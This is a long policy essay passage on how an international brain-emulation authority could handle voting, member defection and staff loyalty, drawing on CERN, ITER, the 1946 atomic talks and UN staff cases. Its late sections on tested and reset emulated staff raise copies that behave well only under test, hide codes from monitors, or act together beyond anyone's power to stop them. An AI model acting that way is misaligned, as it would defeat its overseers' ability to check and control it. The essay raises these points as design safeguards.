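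A charter could make routine work easy to approve and new dangers hard to introduce. The rules below draw on CERN, ITER and the 1946 debate, though the exact numbers are only suggestions.

| Decision | Who decides | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Daily management | The director, unless a simple majority overrules | Work continues within the last approved budget |
| Safety stop | Any two members, for up to 30 days | A stop lapses unless a simple majority extends it |
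| New run, more copies or renewal of a run | Two-thirds of the members | No new copies start; existing ones slow down, then stop after a fixed period |
| Punishing a member | Two-thirds of the others | The member keeps its rights, except during a safety stop |
| Change of purpose | Every member | The old purpose remains in force |

The safety stop requires two members so that one government cannot use it to extort concessions. But even if each member could join only one stop a year, ten members could form five pairs and stop the site for up to 150 days. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it might also prevent a necessary stop late in the year. It would probably be better to let members repeat a stop only if they had evidence that independent safety staff judged to be new.

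Letting a stop lapse after 30 days also carries some risk, because the emulations would restart by default if the members were evenly split over whether a template was dangerous. The charter could require the safety staff to approve the restart, but this would give them considerable power over a project they did not own. At ITER, the host partly decides questions of French safety law, but an emulation host might have other reasons to keep the machines running.

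Members would also disagree about which rule applied. Suppose the director moved fifty copies from studying dementia to studying how people detect lies. The director might call this daily management, while a member that feared the research would be used in interrogations might call it a change of purpose. CERN's Council reduces this problem by defining each programme when approving it and requiring a vote of two-thirds of all members to change the definition later. An emulation authority could similarly define each run by its task, length and number of copies.

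A simple majority should not be able to decide which voting rule applies to a question, because it could avoid the stricter rules by calling everything daily management. The charter might instead let any three members move a question to the next stricter rule. This would cause some delay, but most ordinary work would continue. It would also give the minority some protection without letting them stop the whole project, which might persuade them to stay.

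## Defection by member states

A member that keeps losing votes may leave, and so may one that wins every vote but thinks it would do better alone. A member can also stay but stop sharing what it knows, or secretly build a rival project. If a member starts a war, its partners may decide they can no longer work with it. An emulation authority would need different protection against each of these.

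### Withdrawal

Spain left CERN in 1969, largely over the cost, and came back in 1983. The United States left ITER around 1998, after Congress stopped paying for it, and rejoined in 2003. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on in the meantime and settled on a smaller, cheaper reactor.

Neither Spain nor the United States lost much by leaving. CERN kept publishing, so Spanish physicists could still read its results. The United States returned before anyone had signed the 2006 ITER agreement, and it received the same licences and the same share of construction, about 9 percent, as Russia, which had stayed throughout. The partners had good reason to be lenient because they needed the money. But if a member of an emulation authority expected similar treatment, it could leave, work alone for five years, and rejoin if it failed.

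The treaty they then signed, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), makes leaving more expensive. A member can give notice only after the treaty has been in force for ten years, and it leaves at the end of the following financial year. It still owes its full contribution to construction and, if the reactor is already running, its share of the dismantling cost. The host cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves therefore saves little except its share of the running costs, but it keeps its licences to everything invented before it left.

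Britain left ITER without using this clause because it had belonged only through Euratom, which it left along with the European Union in 2020. After prolonged talks on a return, the government chose in 2023 to expand its own fusion programme instead. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*, any new arrangement would have to reflect the lasting effect of two years in which British researchers could not join Euratom's programme and British firms could not compete for ITER contracts. If the EU joined an emulation authority as one member, the charter would need to specify what happens to the key shares, files and staff of a country that later leaves the EU.

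### Shutting partners out

During the war, British scientists worked on the American bomb under agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 set the terms, and a note the two leaders signed at Hyde Park in 1944 promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Both were secret, even from most members of Congress. In August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch offered to share atomic energy with the whole world, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It prohibited Americans from giving secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain.

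Britain decided in early 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in October 1952. Several of its designers had worked at Los Alamos, so the Americans had shut out a partner that already knew much of what it needed. Excluding Britain mainly delayed its bomb by some years and made two countries pay for the same work.

A published treaty would protect partners better than a private promise between leaders, but perhaps not by much. In American courts, a later act of Congress can override an earlier treaty. Under ITER's export-control exception, a member that passed something like the McMahon Act could withhold its technology without even breaking the agreement. An emulation authority would be especially vulnerable to a member that held most of the computers or wrote most of the software.

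### Secret rivals

While Gromyko was arguing with Baruch in New York, physicists under Igor Kurchatov were building a reactor in Moscow. It started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN commission adopted its report. The Soviet Union had signed no agreement against building it, and the United States was still making bombs and had tested two in the Pacific that July. Neither government was going to stop work while the talks might fail. Countries that negotiate an emulation treaty will probably behave the same way, so the founders should expect some members to join with undisclosed programmes.

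The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was clearer. It signed the convention in 1972 and was one of three governments that kept the official copies. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly made medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people worked there. The convention had no inspectors, and a government that suspected a violation could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

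Outsiders got a hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Firm evidence about Biopreparat came only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, fled to Britain. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted to an illegal weapons programme.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is a more worrying precedent for emulation than the Soviet bomb project. Its laboratories had an innocent use, as would a laboratory that scans brains to study dementia. The state kept them secret even though they employed many more people than the 1,500 to 4,000 that the 2026 memo estimates for a human brain scan. Colleagues might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing, but a government could avoid hiring any by training its own people over ten years.

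### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutions on 30 November 2024. Russia had never been a member. According to CERN's *Russian Federation* (2024), the country had been an observer since 1991 and worked with the laboratory under an agreement that took effect in December 2019. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. Four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council (2022) declared that it intended to end the agreement when it expired, and it confirmed this in December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that Russian citizens who worked for institutions elsewhere could stay.

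About a thousand scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of them stayed at CERN by finding new employers in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. They had more than two years to transfer Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes, and CERN's research director thought they had mostly succeeded.

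CERN did not break with Russia completely, because it kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), near Moscow. JINR is legally an international organisation, although a Ukrainian physicist at CERN told Physics Today that nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its staff are Russian. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end that agreement too, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), but ending it required a two-thirds majority of 16, so it remained in force. JINR cannot start new joint projects, and only its scientists who were already involved may take part. The summary of the CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), held in June, lists no decision on Russia or JINR.

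Russia is still a full member of ITER. It contributes 9.1 percent of the project and supplies parts including the gyrotrons that heat the plasma and one of the large ring-shaped magnets that control it. These details come from Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (September 2026), as carried in Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Cooperation has even grown. In June ITER signed an agreement on research and training with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, and in July Russia's science minister visited the site with a large delegation.

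In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that ITER's rules let members leave but provide no way to expel them. The members could not easily add an expulsion clause, because every party, including Russia, would have to ratify the amendment. *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025) adds that excluding one member would endanger the whole project.

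Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group disagrees. In an article summarised in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she argues that CERN's decision shows the real limit is political will rather than law. The comparison is a little unfair, since CERN only had to let a contract with an observer expire, while ITER would have had to remove a founder whose parts it needed. But she seems to be right about ITER's new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, which no rule obliged it to sign.

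Breaking off relations also harms the side that does it. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, called the specialists returning from CERN a "gift" to Russia. He was presenting an expulsion in a favourable light, and the physicists Meduza quotes expect young Russian researchers to suffer most. His argument would be stronger for an emulation project, because a few returning specialists could make up a large part of a rival programme.

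### When it pays to stay

A simple condition shows when a member would gain by leaving. Suppose a successful project wins a prize worth *V*. A member that stays receives a share *s* of it, worth *sV*. A member that leaves has a chance *q* of winning the whole prize alone, and pays a penalty *c* for going, so leaving is worth *qV* − *c* on average. Staying is better if *sV* is greater than *qV* − *c*. Dividing both sides by *V* gives:

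*s* > *q* − *c*/*V*

With ten equal shares, each member gets 10 percent of the prize. If there is no penalty for leaving, a member with a 50 percent chance of winning alone will leave, because it can expect half the prize by leaving and a tenth by staying. It would stay if its share rose above 50 percent or the penalty rose above 40 percent of the prize. It would also stay with a share of 31 percent and a penalty worth 20 percent of the prize.

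| Chance of winning alone | Share needed with no penalty | Share needed if the penalty is 20% of the prize | Penalty needed with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 20% | Any share | Over 10% of the prize |
| 50% | Over 50% | Over 30% | Over 40% of the prize |
| 80% | Over 80% | Over 60% | Over 70% of the prize |

Intelsat's history fits the condition quite well. In 1964 European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but Forethought notes that they saw their technology was not good enough and decided to bargain for the best terms they could get. Their *q* was close to zero, so a small share was enough. As European technology improved, regional systems such as EUTELSAT began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s.

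Defection is harder to prevent when several members are strong. Suppose three of ten members would each have a 40 percent chance of winning if it alone left. These chances can add up to more than 100 percent because each assumes that the other two stay. Without a penalty, each of the three would need more than 40 percent of the prize to stay, and together those shares would exceed the whole prize. If the other seven members kept 30 percent between them, each of the three would get about 23 percent, and only a penalty of more than about 17 percent of the prize would keep them all from leaving.

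### What the condition leaves out

A member's chance of winning alone rises as the member learns from its partners. Suppose a member with a 20 percent share starts with a 10 percent chance and gains five percentage points a year. With no penalty, leaving becomes the better choice after two years. A penalty worth 20 percent of the prize delays that point to six years. A rule like ITER's, which prevents anyone from leaving for ten years, would keep the member in until its chance had reached 60 percent, and the penalty would then have to exceed 40 percent of the prize to deter it from leaving. The rule would secure ten years of contributions, but it could make the eventual departure more dangerous.

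The condition also sets the value of losing at zero, but losing to a hostile rival could be much worse. The racing model's term for this is enmity. If losing would harm a country as much as winning would benefit it, a member with a 50 percent chance of winning alone has an expected gain of zero from leaving. Even a 10 percent share in a project that is sure to succeed is then worth more.

But the authority might fail too. Suppose a member has a 10 percent share of the prize, *V*, and a 30 percent chance of winning it alone, and the authority's chance has fallen to 50 percent. Staying then brings a tenth of the prize half the time and a loss as large as the prize the other half, an average of −0.45*V*. Leaving averages −0.4*V*, which is slightly better. One important departure could therefore set off others by lowering the authority's chance of success, much as a few large withdrawals can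 start a run on a bank.

A defector that won a decisive lead could refuse to pay the penalty. If the other members can collect only from a defector that loses, the penalty for the member with a 10 percent share and a 50 percent chance of winning has to exceed 80 percent of the prize, twice as much as before.

### Remedies

Giving the leading countries larger shares is the most direct remedy, and Forethought's 52 percent for the United States would satisfy a leader with an even chance of winning alone. It works less well with two or more leaders. It also leaves smaller shares for the other members, whose money and staff the authority needs. Nobody can measure *q* when the shares are set, and a country would have reason to exaggerate its chances in the negotiations. Members could review the shares every few years to reflect changes in strength, but a growing member might then use each review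 to threaten to leave.

Members could pay deposits when they join and lose them if they defect. The authority would already hold the money, so it would not have to collect from a winner. But the deposits might have to be very large. If a lead in emulation were worth $1 trillion, an illustrative figure, it would take a deposit of more than $400 billion to keep a member with a 10 percent share and a 50 percent chance of winning alone. Ten such deposits would total over $4 trillion, while the 2026 memo cites an estimate of tens of billions for the first human emulation. A more realistic deposit of $5 billion would only lower the share needed to keep that member from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. It might deter a government from leaving over an ordinary budget dispute, but not one that expected to win.

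The charter would also have to specify who decides when a member forfeits its deposit. A member that shut its partners out, as the United States did in 1946, should lose its deposit even if it never formally left, while one that left because others had shut it out should get its deposit back. An independent tribunal could decide, provided the deposits were held outside the territory of any member likely to be accused.

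Controlling supplies affects *q* directly. The authority could buy most of the world's output of the fast microscopes and the chemicals used to prepare tissue, or make its members promise not to sell them to a country that leaves. This would probably keep a member that makes none of these things from leaving, but it would do little to stop the United States or China, which could make many of them at home and also have the best chances of succeeding alone. A project can also depend on its members. Each ITER member makes parts that the others lack, so losing any one would hurt the project, and this has helped Russia to stay.

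Inspections would mainly target secret rival programmes. The Soviet Union could run Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme, for so long partly because nobody had the right to visit it. An emulation treaty should require members to declare their existing programmes when they join and let inspectors visit their brain laboratories at short notice, without the host government's agreement. Inspectors should also check microscope makers' sales records, since a forbidden scan can look like medical research.

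Staged disclosure, which Acheson's committee planned for American secrets in 1946, slows the rise in *q*. An emulation authority could share animal data and microscope designs first, and later release its methods for turning scans into models only to members that had accepted inspection and paid their deposits.

The stages also create distrust. Until the last stage, one member knows more than the others and could shut them out. In 1946 the United States was in that position. The authority could reduce this distrust by having its own staff develop the critical methods from the beginning, so that no single government started with them. Even then, members might tire of paying for results they could not see.

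### When a member leaves with methods and copies

Disclosure cannot be reversed, so disclosing the methods in stages helps only until the last stage. After that, the threshold key still protects the stored templates, because a departing member with encrypted copies would need four more key shares to read them. The threshold key would not stop that member from using the methods on someone new. A government that knew how to turn a scan into a working emulation could scan one of its own citizens and hold the only key to that emulation.

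A member that left would need thousands of microscopes and about a year for the scan alone, and the work would be hard to hide from countries that already knew what the member had learned. Inspection and supply controls would therefore still be useful for at least a year after it left. They would be much less useful if the member had kept a readable template from an earlier run, because it would then need only enough chips to run a few copies.

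The authority would also keep members' deposits, but a member with a working template would already have most of what its deposit was meant to stop it from taking. It would have a better reason to stay if the authority still had more to provide, such as improved templates, corrections to faulty ones and time on its computers. Members should therefore receive their shares gradually, as long as they keep the rules, rather than in a single transfer of files. Once a template works, the condition for staying also overstates the incentive to leave, because the authority would have emulations too and a member that left could no longer expect to win the whole prize.

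The other owners would have to be willing to keep a defector out, and the history of the McMahon Act suggests that their willingness may not last. The United States resumed close atomic cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to offer in return. A country thinking of leaving an emulation authority could reasonably expect its former partners to take it back if its own project succeeded.

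## Staff loyalty to home governments

The defences against seizure, deadlock and defection all depend on staff. Engineers would load the templates, technicians would maintain the switches that stop the machines, and inspectors would read the microscope makers' sales records. Nearly all of them would be citizens of a member state, with relatives there and often a job to go back to. A government that could count on a few of them might get a copy of a template without sending soldiers or leaving the treaty.

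### The international civil service

International organisations usually address divided loyalty by creating an international civil service, whose members work only for the organisation. Article 100 of the *UN Charter* forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits member states not to try to influence them. Article 101 puts efficiency, competence and integrity first in hiring, with "due regard" for recruiting as widely across the world as possible.

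UN staff also swear an oath to the same effect. According to Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026), former assistant secretary-general Samir Sanbar said he was not sure the UN still required the oath, now that several former government officials had joined the staff.

CERN's convention repeats Article 100 of the UN Charter almost word for word. But it does not override each member's laws on entry, residence and departure, so a government could lawfully stop a physicist from travelling to Geneva.

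ITER has closer ties to its members' governments. It employs some of its staff directly, and the members second, or lend, the rest, according to Law Insider's *Common use of The Director Clause in Contracts*. The Council, on which every member sits, appoints senior staff proposed by the Director-General. Under conduct standards published by ITU (2017), even seconded staff do not represent their governments. This is a difficult standard to meet for staff whose next promotion may depend on the ministry at home.

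Governments also have mixed feelings about neutral staff. The consultants who planned the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 wanted to give "much weight" to national distribution in hiring. According to the chapter in Atomic Archive, they thought a staff from many countries would help each government feel in close touch with the authority. Members of an emulation authority would probably want the same, but an engineer who helps her government feel in touch could easily start reporting to it on the authority's work.

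### How governments press on staff

In the later 1980s the UN Secretary-General complained repeatedly that member states were arresting and detaining UN officials. Some governments also took a share of their citizens' UN salaries through exit taxes, fees for work permits or contributions to emergency relief. The United States, as host, restricted the travel of staff of certain nationalities. The UN's lawyers found no legal ground to object if the country hosting one of the UN's regional commissions conscripted one of its own citizens on the commission's staff. These cases come from a United Nations study of how Article 100 worked in those years.

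Governments can use favours as well as threats to influence staff. In 1987 UN lawyers advised that a staff member nominated for the French Legion of Honour could accept it only after leaving the UN, because the rules banned honours from governments for anything except war service. The UN also formally censured an official who had passed colleagues a draft of a government's proposal without saying where it came from.

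The Secretary-General argued that staff stay independent as long as they know someone will protect them from interference, prosecution, imprisonment or death. An emulation authority could hardly promise that protection to an engineer whose parents lived in a country that badly wanted a template, because its government could threaten the parents.

Secrecy laws would also put pressure on staff. An engineer who had once worked in her country's classified brain programme might know that it was still running in breach of the treaty, but she could go to prison for telling the authority. A clause like Article 100 would forbid her to take instructions from her government, but it would not exempt her from its criminal law.

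### The American loyalty investigations

In October 1952 a Senate subcommittee began looking for subversives among the roughly 2,000 Americans on the UN's staff. Within two weeks, twelve had refused to say under oath whether they were or had ever been Communists, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to Time's *A Question of Loyalties*. The subcommittee's acting chairman had promised not to interfere in UN affairs, but he accused Secretary-General Trygve Lie of obstruction when Lie told his staff to keep quiet about official business. In *Plate Glass and Politics*, Finkelstein thought the inquiry had quickly become an attack on the Secretariat itself.

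Lie asked three lawyers, an American, a Briton and a Belgian, for advice. Time reported that they advised him to dismiss active members of the American Communist Party. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike May Speak Before Solons About Program* (1952), they also told him to remove staff of other nationalities who had spied on the United States or engaged in subversion against it. In December Lie asked the General Assembly for advice, which the Soviet Union called "rather bizarre".

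A federal grand jury recommended that no American should work for the UN without US security clearance, according to Time's *Runaway Jury*. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans at the UN, with the results sent to the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie. Lie suspended and then dismissed a number of Americans who had refused to answer questions. The US State Department's *Circular airgram* acknowledged that other delegations asked whether Articles 100 and 101 of the UN Charter allowed this. Henri Laugier, a former assistant secretary-general, complained in the French newspaper *Combat* that Lie had let American investigators work inside UN buildings.

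Eleven of the dismissed Americans won their cases before the UN's staff tribunal. *U.N. Judgment Day*, an article hostile to them, blamed the result on Lie's legal manoeuvring. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay the compensation the tribunal had awarded. Most of the eleven had still lost their careers, and the rest of the UN's staff had seen that the same could happen to them.

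The United States had influenced who could keep a job without telling any of these people how to do their work, and Article 100 covers that kind of influence less clearly than it covers instructions. An emulation authority's member governments would have better reasons than the senators to worry about spies, and would surely want to vet their own citizens. But a government that grants security clearances can choose which of its citizens the authority employs, and can withdraw the clearance of anyone who displeases it. The authority could do its own vetting instead and let governments submit evidence, although it would have trouble checking secret evidence.

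### Khrushchev's three-part leadership

In September 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with a committee of three: one person from the Western countries, one from the communist ones and one from the rest. He was angry at how Dag Hammarskjöld, who held the post, was handling the crisis in the Congo. The following year he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

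Hammarskjöld replied that an international official could have sympathies and still act impartially, much as a judge does. Khrushchev's proposal failed, and after Hammarskjöld died in 1961, the Soviet Union accepted a single successor.

Khrushchev had reason to doubt that international officials could be neutral, but his proposal to replace the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one from each bloc, was a poor remedy. If each could block the others, the office would deadlock whenever the great powers disagreed, which is when members most need someone to act. An emulation authority run this way could not start a safety stop until all three blocs agreed.

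### Secondment from the Soviet Union and China

Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 and moved to a planning office in 1981. His last contract, which ran until December 1983, described him as seconded from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 his department told him it planned to ask for an extension. The next day he applied for asylum in the United States, and on 10 February he told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from his government posts.

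The UN let Yakimetz's contract lapse. According to a United Nations summary (1987), a senior aide to the Secretary-General told the *New York Times* that an extension had needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused". The UN later conceded that it could legally have offered him a career post. It claimed to have considered him fairly, and its tribunal accepted this without asking for details.

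In 1987 the International Court of Justice found, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. The ruling was narrow because the judges had decided not to retry the case and looked only for errors of law. They also pointed out that no resolution supported the "widely held belief" that staff who cut their ties with home no longer qualify for UN jobs, although some delegates had said so in 1953.

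Three Chinese verbatim reporters, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, did better. Their department recommended all three for permanent careers in 1989. The UN instead asked the Chinese mission to extend their secondment by two years. The mission agreed to extend it only until the end of the year and offered to name replacements. By then Qiu and Yao had joined protests against Beijing's treatment of student demonstrators, and all three were afraid to go home. They said the mission had been demanding part of their salaries and wanted them removed because they had refused to pay.

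In *Judgement No. 482* (1990), the United Nations Administrative Tribunal considered the cases of three staff members whose contracts the UN had not renewed after China refused its consent. The tribunal looked for documents setting out what posts they had left and could return to. It found none, so it concluded that they had never been on secondment and that the UN should not have asked for China's consent or deferred to its refusal. It held that the decision not to renew their contracts was incompatible with Article 100 of the UN Charter. It did not rule on the salary payments because the staff members had raised them too late.

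In its defence, the UN argued that keeping the three would disrupt a rotation system under which an institute in Beijing trained its Chinese-language staff, and that replacements would be immensely hard to find elsewhere. The tribunal called this speculation. But an emulation authority might well defer to a member state's wishes about who stayed if that state trained most of the world's experts in tracing neurons. The three also automatically lost their right to live in the United States when their jobs ended, so they depended on the US immigration office as well as on the UN and China.

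### Whether nationality changes decisions

A few researchers have tried to measure how much nationality affects international officials' decisions. The economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the European Commissioners for agriculture, who control the EU's largest single fund. They compared the share of the EU budget each country received while it supplied the commissioner to the share it received at other times. Supplying the commissioner raised a country's share by about one percentage point, worth roughly €850 million a year.

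Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges at the International Court of Justice vote for their own country about 90 percent of the time when it is a party to the case. Judges with no tie to either party should favour a given one about half the time on average. In the Yakimetz case, the Soviet judge voted with the majority on the Charter question, and the three dissenters came from the United States, Britain and Norway. But the Italian judge also sided with the majority, so the vote did not simply follow Cold War alliances.

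Commissioners and judges are an imperfect guide to how engineers would behave, because national governments nominate them and their nationalities are public. Ordinary staff have less discretion and more supervisors, so the effects on them may be smaller. But commissioners' bias shows up in a published budget, where other countries can complain about it, while an engineer's secret copying of a template might not appear in any statistics.

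### Khan and Fuchs

The most damaging leak from a jointly owned nuclear business came from a man who was not a citizen of any of the owner countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. His job included translating German documents about centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

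Khan volunteered to help Pakistan, so it did not have to press him. If Urenco's treaty had included a clause like Article 100, it would not have covered Khan, who worked for a subcontractor, or Pakistan, which had not signed the treaty. An emulation authority that bought microscopes and software from outside would work with many people employed by its suppliers, and its rules on vetting and access would have to cover them too.

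Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled the Nazis, became a British citizen and went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. By then he had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union for about three years, out of conviction. He confessed in 1950. Screeners who checked only for pressure from his country of birth would have cleared him, because he opposed its Nazi government.

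Some staff might leak emulation technology out of conviction, as Klaus Fuchs did with atomic secrets. An engineer might come to believe that the copies were suffering and smuggle one out to free it, or publish a template so that no group of governments could own a person. If the copies really were suffering, it would be hard to call the engineer simply disloyal. The authority could reduce the motive to leak by letting staff take such complaints to someone outside the chain of command.

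### Testing and resetting copies

The authority might also avoid the problem by using copies of emulations as staff. Shulman proposes testing copies of a saved emulation exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software that runs them. If they passed, further copies would work the short shifts described earlier and agree to be deleted before experience could change their values.

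Shulman also applies this to inspection. If two governments distrusted each other, each would supply copies from a line of emulations it trusted. The copies would work as one team inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and both governments could watch everything the team saw and heard. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The team's outgoing messages would be short and public, which would make it difficult to hide codes in them. After the visit, the inspectors would return to their saved state, so they would forget what they had seen.

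Resetting an emulated inspector's memory after each visit would ease the 1946 consultants' worry about trade secrets, because the inspector could examine every microscope design in a plant, report only a verdict, and then forget the designs.

A team with one copy from each of ten members would be very expensive at first. On the 2026 memo's figures, it would need 100,000 to 400,000 chips, and an eight-hour visit would cost $1.6 to $6.4 million. That is affordable for a visit to a suspected scanning plant but too expensive for routine visits to hundreds of hospitals.

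The proposal also assumes that the emulation is accurate enough to have the same loyalties as the person scanned. The emulation must not be able to tell a staged situation from a real one, or it could behave well only in tests. Reading loyalty directly from the software would take a much better theory of the brain than running the emulation does, and nobody has one. The program around the team must also be secure, but a host with the computers on its territory might feed the inspectors false pictures. Each government would also have to trust that the others had not trained their copies to hide something.

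Even if all this worked, an inspector who forgets every visit after being reset could not notice that a wall had moved since the last one unless someone kept records, and those records might contain the secrets that resetting was supposed to protect. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that evolution and culture have long shaped people to be loyal to their teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. He also notes that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

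### What the tests would do to the copies

To find out whether an emulation would give in if a government threatened her daughter, testers would have to make a copy believe that her daughter was in danger. They might do this hundreds of times with small variations, deleting the frightened copy each time. The person could consent before the scan, but then every copy would know that such tests happen and might suspect that any threat was staged. Living with that suspicion would be grim, even for a copy that ran for only an hour, but it might also help keep a copy loyal during a real threat, because she could never rule out a test.

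Whether deleting a copy amounts to death is disputed. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A copy deleted after a test is in a worse position than the person who uses the machine, because no one is left with the copy's memories of its last hour.

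The authority would also have to decide what counts as passing. The UN tribunal objected in 1990 that the Secretary-General was trying the Chinese reporters "for their imputed intentions". Testing copies would improve on this by replacing guesses about intentions with evidence of behaviour, but the authority could still reject someone for what a copy did under extreme pressure that the original never faced. If the testers selected for obedience to the director, they would also weed out the copies that would refuse an unlawful order. Loyalty to the authority's charter would be a better criterion, although it is harder to test because people disagree about what a charter means.

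### A hundred people or a hundred copies

If each person on a staff of 100 has an independent 2 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100). If the staff are instead 100 copies of one template with the same 2 percent chance, there is a 98 percent chance that none is disloyal and a 2 percent chance that all are. The average number of disloyal staff is two in both cases.

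Which staff is safer depends on how many people it takes to steal a template. The table is based on the assumption that disloyal staff can find one another and cooperate.

| Disloyal staff needed for a theft | 100 independent people | 100 copies of one template | 10 copies of each of 10 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 18% |
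| 6 | 1.5% | 2% | 18% |

A staff copied from one template is much safer than a staff of different people when one person acting alone could do the damage. Requiring several people to act together doesn't make the copied staff any safer, because if the template is disloyal, there will be as many conspirators as the job needs. A disloyal copied staff could also do far more than steal a file, since nobody would be left to report it or shut the machines down.

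A small change in the rules would make a staff drawn from ten templates a much better compromise than it appears in the table. If every sensitive task required copies of two different templates, the risk would fall from 18 to 1.6 percent.

The figures for independent people are probably too high, because spies for rival governments would have little reason to help each other and might never discover each other. The figures for copies are probably too low. Copies stay alike only while their experiences are similar, so a long-running copy could turn disloyal on its own. Anyone who stole a copy, such as a government, could also try ten thousand arguments, bribes and threats on it until one worked, then use that one on the authority's whole staff.

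### Pairs, contracts and secondment

Armed forces use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may handle a weapon alone, and each person in the pair must be able to recognise a forbidden act by the other. An emulation authority could apply the same rule to the rooms where computers hold unencrypted templates. If 100 people whose loyalties are independent of one another work in 50 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair are disloyal is 2 percent, compared with the 60 percent in the table. Letting staff choose their own shifts would lose most of this advantage.

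Pairs should also mix nationalities. If each government has a 2 percent chance of deciding to compel its citizens on the staff, and always succeeds when it tries, two citizens of the same country will both give in 2 percent of the time. Two people from countries that act independently will both give in only 0.04 percent of the time. Allies act less independently, so a Canadian and an American would be a weaker safeguard than a Canadian and an Indian. Mixed pairs may, however, trust each other less and work more slowly.

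The two-person rule protects files and machines better than it protects knowledge. Fuchs could remember much of what he gave away, and an engineer who understood how to turn scans into models could explain the method to her home government from memory. The authority could divide the methods among several groups so that few people knew all of them, though this would hinder the research somewhat. Emulated staff would pose less of a risk because they could not leave the building and the authority could reset them.

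Long contracts address the weakness in the Yakimetz case, because a person with a career post does not need a government's consent every few years to keep it. But permanent staff can still have families at home. They may also fall behind in a field that changes quickly, and the authority would find it harder to remove someone it had begun to distrust. Contracts of about ten years, renewable only by the authority, might be a reasonable compromise.

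Banning secondment would remove the clearest conflict of interest, since nobody on the staff would have a government post to return to. But it would make recruitment harder while the field has fewer than 500 specialists, many of whom would want to keep their university or laboratory jobs. Governments might also contribute less if they could not lend people and get them back with new skills. The authority could therefore accept secondees for animal research, where it would publish the results anyway, and exclude them from work on human scans and templates.

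Staff who gave up their posts at home would need something in return. The Chinese reporters had to ask their employer for protection when it was about to dismiss them, in a country where their visas ended with their jobs. Member states could agree beforehand that anyone who leaves the authority may settle with their family in any of several countries and receive their pension there. These guarantees would cost much less than a scanning plant and would make a threat to cancel someone's passport much less frightening, but they would not help relatives who stayed at home.
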